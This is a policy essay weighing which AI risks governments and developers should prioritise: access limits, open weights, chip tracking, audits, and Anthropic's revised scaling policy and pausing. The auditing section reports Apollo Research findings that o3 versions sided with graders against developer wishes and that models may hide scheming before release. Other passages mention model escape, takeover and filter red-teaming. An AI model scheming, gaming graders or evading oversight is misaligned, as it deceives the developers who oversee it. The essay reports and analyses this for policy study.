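A company that offers a dangerous capability only to vetted users keeps it from most attackers but also from most honest people, which gives those with access an advantage over them. Davidson and colleagues describe exclusive access as one route to a coup.

The case for restriction is strongest in biology, where few people need detailed help with viruses and one attacker could kill millions. Even a short delay is useful. Kapoor and Narayanan, who generally oppose such restrictions, accept in their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

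Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restriction because it relies on a single barrier. Nuclear controls worked tolerably because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and other states can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They also recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption mostly protects the people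 who use it, which is not true of instructions for making a virus more contagious.

American officials have already shown they will act abruptly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards.

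Narrower rules would do less damage. A government can restrict a model's help with hazardous virology and leave the rest of the model open to everyone. It can give legislators, courts and outside testers the strongest models whenever the executive gets them. It can also make each restriction expire unless officials justify renewing it. Rules should also cover the developer's own staff, because a model too dangerous for customers may be too dangerous for employees to use unsupervised.

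### Open model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anyone with suitable hardware can remove the safety training and use the model without a company seeing what they ask. But people who run their own copy don't depend on a company that could raise its prices, report them to the police or censor answers on a government's orders.

Open weights probably disperse power less than their supporters hope. Running a large model on millions of tasks takes many chips, and few organizations own that many. An open model makes a small hospital or newspaper more independent, but still leaves it less powerful than a government with its own data centers.

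Plan A, the proposal for a verified international slowdown, would from 2030 ban companies from training new open-weight models but require them to publish the research behind their closed ones. Astral Codex Ten explains that any company with as much computing power could then build a comparable model. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Publishing research instead of weights softens the conflict between limiting misuse and keeping rivals competitive, because the research is useful to a rival company but not to a lone terrorist without a data center.

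The ban might also sacrifice little, because companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion to train. The latest open models cost more than $100 million. But most open models are Chinese, so the ban would need China's agreement. Astral Codex Ten warns that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban and drop the duty to publish. Legislators could guard against that by making the ban lapse if companies stop publishing.

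### One project or several

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains the case for having fewer developers. A single organization could cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, so each additional capable developer adds to the danger. Developers who expect the winner to take everything also have a reason to cut corners. Governments could reduce both problems by merging projects or running one jointly. But BlueDot also warns that too much centralization could lead to AI-enabled authoritarianism.

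Having more developers can raise the risk of a disaster while lowering the risk of a seizure of power, as some invented figures show. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of releasing a disastrous system, and a 10% chance of having leaders who would support a seizure of power. Suppose also that a seizure succeeds only if the leaders of every developer support it. With one developer, the chance of a disaster is 2% and the chance of a seizure is 10%. With three, they are 5.9% and 0.1%. With 30, the chance of a disaster reaches 45%, while a seizure becomes almost impossible. Under these assumptions, two or three developers are safer than one or 30.

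The example assumes that the developers act independently. If all three obey the same president, they offer no more protection against him than one would. If they race one another, each is likely to be more careless than it would be alone. The safest arrangement would be a few developers that answer to different authorities and face a common limit on how fast they may advance.

Plan A aims for a shared ceiling on AI capability, with 10 to 15 companies below it. Astral Codex Ten is sympathetic to the plan, but on whether it would work says "Who knows?" One commenter there asked what would stop the people who set the ceiling from keeping AI scarce for their own profit. It would help to publish the criteria for raising the ceiling and to let companies and legislatures challenge the decisions. A single national project would have no such outside challengers unless the law created them.

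### Tracking chips and users

Governments can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the AI chips are. Critics of Plan A said that tracking the chips would require a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules would fall on chip factories, large buyers and data centers, which would have to register and accept inspections. The essay compares these rules with American rules on the tranquilizer Xanax, which burden drug makers, pharmacies and doctors but have not led to dictatorship.

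Ordinary devices would be exempt because they are nearly useless for training frontier models. Training one on household devices would take an estimated 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful attempt to train a model on scattered hardware reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used proper AI chips. One advanced AI chip, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000. The Trump administration already told chipmakers in January 2026 to verify their customers' identities and physical security, as part of its policy on sales to China, and hardly anyone objected.

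This argument is persuasive about the rules as written, but less so about their enforcement. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one reader imagined immigration agents with a bigger budget hunting for illegal data centers and raiding the wrong people. Another replied that such agents could do their job by closing a building and sending everyone home. That reply works as long as training needs a huge building. If training moved to cheap hardware, the critics' fears would become more realistic.

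Tracking users is a bigger threat to liberty, and companies already do it. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. Plan A would stop consumer AI companies from keeping any record of conversations. That would protect dissidents, but it would also eliminate logs that could expose someone working towards a biological weapon. One compromise would be to keep only the conversations that biological-hazard filters flag, delete them after a fixed period and require a court order before any official could read them.

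### How each measure affects the three risks

The entries below are judgments about direction, based on the mechanisms above. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Measure | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Authoritarian misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous models | Lower, because amateurs lose expert help (disputed: open models catch up within months) | Little change, because developers still use the models themselves | Higher, because insiders gain an advantage over everyone else |
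| Ban new open-weight models | Lower, because filters stay on and companies can cut users off | Lower, because fewer people can run systems that nobody can recall | Disputed: police states lose free tools, but citizens depend on a few companies |
| Merge developers into one project | Lower, because there are fewer places to steal a model from | Disputed: racing at home stops, but foreign rivals may speed up | Higher, because one chain of command controls the best AI |
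| Track AI chips | Little change, because using a finished model takes few chips | Lower, because limits on training become enforceable | Disputed: inspectors could also uncover a secret project, or abuse their powers |
| Track users | Lower, because attackers leave a trail | Little change | Higher, because the state can learn what its critics ask |

None of these measures indisputably lowers all three risks. A ban on new open-weight models comes closest, and user tracking has the clearest drawback. A government that adopts a measure from a row marked "higher" should put the safeguard against abuse in the same law, because officials are rarely quick to limit a power they have gained.

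### Which companies to audit

Outside audits can reduce all three risks, because the same visit can cover a company's biological safeguards, its tests for misalignment and who can alter its models. Finding enough auditors is difficult. Brundage would focus on a narrow set of risks at the few dozen most capable companies, or fewer. He says he is trying to make sure that the seventh most capable company has the biggest risks under control, and that it is too late to cover the 70th.

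In the long run, Brundage's institute, AVERI, has the broader ambition of making auditing "effective and universal", as he wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*. The fullest account of its plans is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that auditors cover social harms such as addiction to AI, as well as misuse, unintended behavior and security. The paper estimates that the specialized organizations employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI.

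It also describes four levels of audit, two of which are practical now or soon. A "limited" audit takes a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. It can find dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards, but it relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. A "moderate" audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditors repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They can catch negligence and selective reporting, but probably not determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited audits for frontier AI in general and moderate audits for the most advanced companies.

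Suppose auditors can supply 900 person-months of work a year, the output of 75 people. A limited audit takes 15 person-months and a moderate one takes 45. At $30,000 per person-month, they cost $450,000 and $1.35 million, which fits the estimates above. Suppose also that 100 companies together pose 100 points of risk, with 4 points from each of 20 leaders and a quarter of a point from each of 80 followers. A limited audit leads to changes that remove 20% of a company's risk, and a moderate one leads to changes that remove 50%.

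| Use of the 900 months | Risk removed now | Risk removed if each follower rises to 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate audits of the 20 leaders | 40 of 100 points | 40 of 160 points |
| Limited audits of the 20 leaders and 40 followers | 18 of 100 points | 24 of 160 points |

In both columns, auditing leaders in more depth reduces risk more than spreading audits across more developers. Cutting one leader's audit from moderate to limited gives up 1.2 points of risk reduction and frees enough time for limited audits of two followers. Those two audits make up for the loss only if each follower carries at least 3 points of risk, three quarters of a leader's.

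The worry about companies far down the list is still justified. In the right-hand column, the best use of the auditors leaves 120 of the 160 points in place. Doubling the number of auditors would allow limited audits of 60 followers but remove only 12 more points. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives a projection that the number of models above the computing threshold in Illinois's law will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly, since some will have several of those models, but it could still outgrow the supply of auditors. Protection against the 70th company will have to come mostly from measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as DNA screening.

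Capability is also a crude guide to danger, because some developers have much weaker safeguards than others. In the example, any follower with more than 4 points of risk should take a leader's place on the list, however weak its models are. Auditors therefore need an inexpensive way to spot careless companies, such as incident reports or tests of public models.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes a separate argument for examining models in depth. It argues that a model may start to scheme partway through training and learn to hide it before release, so outsiders should examine earlier versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in one of Apollo's experiments on versions of OpenAI's o3 model, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the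 time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this work itself, but a brief test of the finished model could not show such a change.

### Finding the auditors

Illinois has made the first attempt to require audits by law. Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety act on 6 July 2026, and annual independent audits will be required from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which follows Brundage's advice to cover few companies. But the audits are shallow, because the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good.

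Industry groups say even this is too much. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objects that companies would face fines of up to $3 million even though frontier AI has no certified auditors or accepted auditing standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies have until 2028 to prepare and that the legal duty will itself create auditors.

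Demand for audits will attract firms, but it can't make them competent by a fixed date. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the big accounting firms know how to check compliance but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that experience, but many have research ties to the companies they would examine, and the Illinois law forbids shared financial interests. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company and would profit from a new auditing profession, but NetChoice, which wants the opposite policy, describes the same gap.

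California is trying to increase the supply of independent AI auditors. According to the California State Senate, a law that takes effect on 1 January creates a voluntary system for independent verification organizations and sets requirements for their expertise. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

Technology has helped more with secrecy than with staffing. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested a small Google model without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. MINT Research reports that the encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost and that the main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review. Standard contracts would make later audits cheaper. Until those exist, a law requiring full audits of hundreds of companies would probably produce many signed reports backed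 by little scrutiny.

### The harms that wait

Brundage would leave some harms for later, such as job losses, dependence on chatbots and smaller attacks. He also expects society to miss many easy benefits of AI because nobody is working hard enough to obtain them. The burden is uneven. Everyone benefits when a government prevents a pandemic, but the delay in addressing other problems harms the clerk who loses her job and the teenager who cannot stop talking to a chatbot, while an executive with shares in an AI company may benefit overall.

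Governments can more safely delay action on some of these harms than on others. They can compensate people for lost wages afterwards, at least in part. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May for the Knight First Amendment Institute that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable, so delay had not yet hurt workers much overall. But nobody can give a child back several years spent dependent on a chatbot, or compensate the victims of a bombing.

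When policy restricts AI, the lost benefits are the easiest harm to overlook, because a patient who dies for lack of an undiscovered drug never learns what would have saved her. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one reader argued that halting AI ten years ago would have prevented AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Another replied that AlphaFold does one narrow task, so a halt aimed at superintelligence could have spared it. Both points are sound. Careful wording would exempt systems like AlphaFold, but a crude limit would catch them because they use the same kind of neural network as the AI it targets.

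Much of the neglect of lesser harms is unnecessary, because addressing them often takes different people from those who work on catastrophic risks. A school that wants to limit chatbots has little need for an expert on virus design, and a labor department can improve unemployment insurance without staff from CAISI. Triage is justified where two harms compete for the same scarce resource, such as time on the floor of Congress or the attention of frontier auditors. Adding checks for addiction to every audit could crowd out work on weapons if the same team did both, but much less so if psychologists with their own budget did the checks.

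Some measures reduce both everyday and catastrophic risks. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended against hackers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend using AI to find weaknesses in their systems and paying outside experts to report flaws. This would prevent ordinary extortion as well as an attack on a whole region's electricity. They add that people who disagree about AI's dangers already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the federal government has acted on none of these. A government short of time should start with measures like these, because they remain useful even if its ranking of the risks is wrong.

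### Who decides what to leave

Funders, researchers and company executives now set many of the priorities by choosing what to work on, and they don't need anyone's permission. When a government leaves some citizens unprotected so that it can protect others, it owes the unprotected citizens a decision made by people they can vote out.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says a government needs a better justification when it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. An emergency order that closed every open-model project because of a feared virus would do all three. Governments practising triage are tempted to issue such orders because they start from the belief that time is short.

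A legislature can make triage more legitimate at little cost by publishing a list of the harms it has put off addressing, naming an agency responsible for each and setting a date to reconsider them. People harmed by the delay cannot challenge the decision if officials never admit to it. The legislature can also tax some of the gains from AI to compensate these people.

### The comparison with medicine

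Emergency workers face a similar problem after a train crash. Those using START, a triage method common among American rescuers, spend about a minute on each casualty, checking breathing, circulation and the ability to follow simple instructions. People who can walk wait for treatment. Someone who still isn't breathing after a rescuer opens the airway gets no further treatment while others need help.

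Brundage's lists rank outcomes by how bad they are. Medical triage offers a useful correction, because rescuers also consider whether treatment will make a difference. If MIRI's researchers are right that partial measures cannot prevent an AI takeover, strict triage would shift all effort from those measures to a halt or to other dangers. Rescuers also recheck waiting casualties, because a patient who seemed stable may be bleeding internally. Governments should review the harms they have put off addressing for the same reason.

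Setting priorities for AI risks also differs from treating crash victims in other ways. Officials have to rank disasters that have never happened, whereas a rescuer can see the injuries. Some of the people who help set AI priorities work for the companies that create the danger, unlike rescuers, who did not cause the crash. Reducing one AI risk can also increase another, which doesn't happen when a rescuer sets a passenger's leg. For example, a single national AI project might prevent a reckless race but also give a president the means to stay in power.

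Some less severe harms from AI could make the worst cases more likely if they are neglected. People who lose their jobs and their trust in government may support a leader who promises to remove legal limits, and people who depend on a chatbot for advice are easier for its owner to influence. These harms deserve some early attention, even from a government that puts catastrophes first.

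## What one developer or state should do when others do not act

Anthropic can slow its own research but not OpenAI's, and the US Congress cannot pass laws for China. A developer or government has to decide how much to give up for safety when its rivals may give up nothing. Its decision depends partly on whether it considers all the risk the world faces or only the risk it adds.

### Absolute and marginal risk

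Absolute risk is the total risk that a system or the whole industry poses, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk that one actor adds to the risk others already pose. If existing developers pose a 10% risk of catastrophe and a new developer would raise it to 11%, the absolute risk with the new developer is 11% and that developer's marginal risk is one percentage point.

A new developer may think the benefits of its products justify adding one percentage point to a 10% risk of catastrophe. If five new developers reason this way and each adds a point, the risk rises to 15%. Each is right about its own contribution, but nobody decided that a 15% risk was acceptable. Established companies can reason the same way. If five of them account for two points each of the original ten, each can truthfully say that eight points would remain if it stopped, even though all ten would disappear if all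 five stopped.

A company's marginal risk can also be negative. If it adds one percentage point of risk but persuades its rivals to adopt safeguards that remove two, the total falls from 10% to 9%. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this was the reason for founding Anthropic. He asks recruits who chose the company for a particular safety practice to tell the firms they turned down, and says those firms then take more interest in the practice. But he admits that a safety-minded company at the frontier also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's marginal risk is positive or negative.

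### If-then commitments

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky and METR developed if-then commitments, with few references to rivals. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguard Y in place or delay the model until the safeguard is ready. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a company should do if it does.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks for their laws.

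Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons and protection against some kinds of model theft.

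Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 was less firm than it sounded. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released its first model with ASL-3 protections without the detailed warning tests it had promised for ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text.

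The policy also had an escape clause, which at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any rival that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore consider the commitments conditional in principle, though they fault Anthropic for letting people believe otherwise.

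### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to stop if safeguards fell short | No such promise |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic, subject to the escape clause | Modest plans for Anthropic, and stronger recommendations for the whole industry |
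| Protection against theft by states | Part of a future safety level | An industry recommendation only |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of specific goals, which do not bind the company |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, which assess overall risk and cover some internal models |

Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it promised to keep at least ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But it turned its stronger standards into advice for the industry. Under those standards, a developer whose models can automate AI research should make a "strong argument" that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following that advice on its own.

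The new policy has special rules for marginal risk, which apply when Anthropic concludes that the industry is imposing a high risk but goes ahead partly because its own share is small. In its risk report, Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a large absolute risk. If the marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to hide a 15% risk by citing only its own one-point contribution, but they do not stop it from accepting that risk.

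An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- **Competitors are careful.** If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of safety, and delay if it has to.
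- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers the situation Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for, a close race in which at least one capable rival is careless. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but admits that it will often not know enough to tell which case applies.

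### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic did. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

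These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent one. If a rival's filters stopped 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 95% to stopping 25% and still be more protective than the rival. The test of overall risk should rule out such a large cut, but it considers only the risk added by one company's change, so several companies could each pass it while together making the world noticeably more dangerous.

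In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It gave itself more discretion than OpenAI did, because it did not list conditions. Anthropic's policy is stricter than either on minimum safeguards, which do not depend on what rivals do. However, its higher safeguards have become recommendations, while OpenAI's remain requirements until the company announces an exception.

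### After Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that the company could still pause whenever it chose, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews of risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, narrowed the threshold for AI-accelerated research. It also guaranteed full risk reports to only 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of versions. Zinner checked the policy page in November and found nothing newer than the August risk report (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

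Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. At that rate, two years of progress happen in one. If better hardware and methods normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, at the doubled rate they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. He adds that Anthropic had not said which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders could not check the forecast.

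Meeting the threshold requires ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of Claude's alignment and stronger attempts to defeat Anthropic's own filters. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished part of this work, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, on 6 October, almost three months early. Outside review also becomes compulsory if the risk report for a model that crosses the threshold is heavily redacted.

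None of these measures requires a delay. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead might require one, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic therefore passed the most serious threshold in its policy without a clear duty to slow down. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, thought that at about this level of capability the old version would have required security that Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years. The company removed that requirement less than nine months before it met the threshold.

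Anthropic slowed down somewhat anyway. It delayed its next training run by six weeks. This was not a response to the announcement of 10 November, because its first prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October. On 30 November Amodei added a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, paused general release of new ones and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

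Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that only Anthropic knows when training was due to begin, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The post still accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside the company may be able to check such claims in future. But even a real voluntary delay gives rivals little reason to plan on Anthropic's restraint, because the company can end it at any time.

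### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each party would do better if all showed restraint but loses by showing it alone. With Karnofsky's additions, the argument runs:

1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would continue and set the pace.
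3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence others.
4. This loss could do more harm than the pause would prevent.
5. Nobody can specify reliably in advance when a lone pause would be worthwhile.
6. A developer should therefore promise what it can do alone and press for rules that bind everyone.

Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion. His argument still has to be judged on its merits, and some of its premises are much stronger than others.

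One company can cause a disaster alone, even though the overall danger depends on what everyone does. If a misaligned model escapes from Anthropic, the danger of OpenAI's models will not reduce the harm.

#### Whether rivals would continue

Anthropic conceded in February that a situation where rivals race past a careful company had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky expects it to arise because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the common comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses in its title. In that dilemma, every player prefers everyone holding back to everyone racing, so a verifiable agreement solves the problem. A company that wants to race whatever the others do will not sign such an agreement, and only a law can stop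 it.

Later events suggest the leaders are more willing to cooperate than Karnofsky thought. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development. In September, the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace. Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. These are only statements, and the companies have not agreed to a joint pause.

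Competition law is one obstacle to coordination, since rivals that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four arrangements that rely on trust to different degrees. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause under set conditions, hire one auditor whose findings would trigger a pause for all of them, or be required by law to pause. A law would reduce the antitrust risk most and also bind companies that refuse to join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that some forms of coordination need government support.

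#### What a pause would cost

A company that stopped training for a few months would keep its staff and existing models, and the staff could go on studying those models. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment. The company would lose more the longer it paused, as rivals' newer models developed faults it could not study in its own older ones and customers moved elsewhere.

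Anthropic's experience suggests that it can withstand short delays. By Amodei's account, it held back its Mythos model from February to June and gave up much of a several-month lead. In November it still raised a record sum from investors, and its shares rose on the day it announced a new six-week delay. But a delay of that length uses up half of a three-month lead, so a company could not repeat it often without falling behind. A company that had already lost its lead would find such delays harder to withstand.

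Williams and Freund argue that a pause would also be a credible signal of danger and might prompt governments to act. They doubt that a company would have the same effect if it reported unacceptable risk but carried on regardless. Karnofsky replies that in the politics of early 2026 a lone pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company is more credible in proposing that everyone slow down when it is winning. He may have been right about February, but the Hugging Face break-in and METR's findings have since made such a warning easier to believe.

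#### Whether to promise in advance

Karnofsky's best evidence is about how hard it is to write good promises. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that had promised to pause when its models became dangerous would not have known when to do so. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its models had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that they had would have been so burdensome.

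He reports that ambitious but achievable promises worked much better. The commitment to make Claude resist attempts to extract weapons information got researchers, engineers and sales staff to cooperate on filters that many of them would otherwise have neglected. By contrast, nobody knew how to keep the promise of security against the best-resourced states.

This supports dropping some promises, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept so few. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval for every model above a certain capability. It could have kept either promise without predicting when a pause would help.

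### Promises, trust and honesty

Much of the anger about version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came from people who felt deceived. Critics who debated Karnofsky's defence online said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said people had relied on this when choosing their careers. Zvi also concluded, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

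Karnofsky answered that getting one company to pause alone was never one of his main goals for such policies, that he always expected them to change greatly, and that the early proposals included escape clauses. He has said so before. His critics replied that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes burdensome. They are right about what "commitment" means, whatever Karnofsky intended, because people plan around what a company says in public.

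Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Williams and Freund think the third option was best, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate its marginal risk. They also value the risk reports, because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

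They made two further objections that Anthropic has partly met. In March, they said a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei did so in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and his November proposals went further. They also complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". METR's access has reduced that problem, but Anthropic still controls much of what the public may read.

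One forum critic pointed out that a company's carefulness can change, and that a careful company becomes less careful if it speeds up to match a careless one. Supporters of the collective-action argument have not answered this point. Their argument depends on Anthropic remaining safer than its rivals while keeping up with them. The more Anthropic has to copy its rivals to stay in front, the less the world gains from having it there.

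### The theory of the second best

*The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, explains how a good policy can backfire when others do not do their part. It shows that when an ideal outcome depends on several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting more of the others may not improve the outcome and may make it worse.

A polluting monopoly is the usual example. The ideal economy has competition and a tax on pollution. A monopoly keeps output low to raise its prices, which also reduces pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but cannot pass the tax, output and pollution both rise, and people may end up worse off than they were with neither competition nor the tax.

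Suppose two developers, one careful and one careless, are racing to build a very powerful AI system. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one builds it first and 30% if the careless one does. A pause for safety research would cut either developer's risk to 5%, but a developer that pauses alone is likely to lose the race.

| Policy | Chance that the careful developer is first | Total risk |
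|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 70% | 16% |
| Both pause | 70% | 5% |
| Only the careful one pauses | 20% | 25% |

In this example, a pause by the careful developer alone is worse than no pause, but that result depends heavily on the figures. A lone pause would reduce the total risk if the careful developer had a big enough lead to keep at least a 56% chance of winning. It would also do so if the careless developer's risk were below 12% instead of 30%, because it would then matter less who won. Someone who thinks Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals should therefore be more willing to support a pause by Anthropic alone.

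A short delay can reduce total risk even when a long one does not. If a few weeks of work cut the careful developer's risk from 10% to 7% and its chance of winning from 70% to 65%, the total risk would fall from 16% to about 15%. By this reasoning, Anthropic's recent delays make sense even to someone who accepts the company's case against an open-ended pause.

Lipsey and Lancaster showed only that partial compliance might be harmful, so a developer or state should examine each measure separately. Their theory does not justify doing nothing, though people sometimes use it that way. Many safeguards reduce risk whatever rivals do. Filters against biological weapons still stop a would-be attacker who uses Claude, even if another company's model lacks them. Incident reports and controls on a company's internal AI agents also keep most of their value when no one else adopts them.

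Security against theft is more valuable when rivals are careless, because a stolen model lets them catch up without doing any safety work. Anthropic's policy reflects this by basing its recommended level of security on the threat from attackers outside any credible safety regime. Yet Anthropic turned that standard into an industry recommendation. According to Karnofsky, it did so because of how much full protection would slow development. That may justify a slower timetable for security, but it is a different argument from the one about collective action.

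### The argument from China

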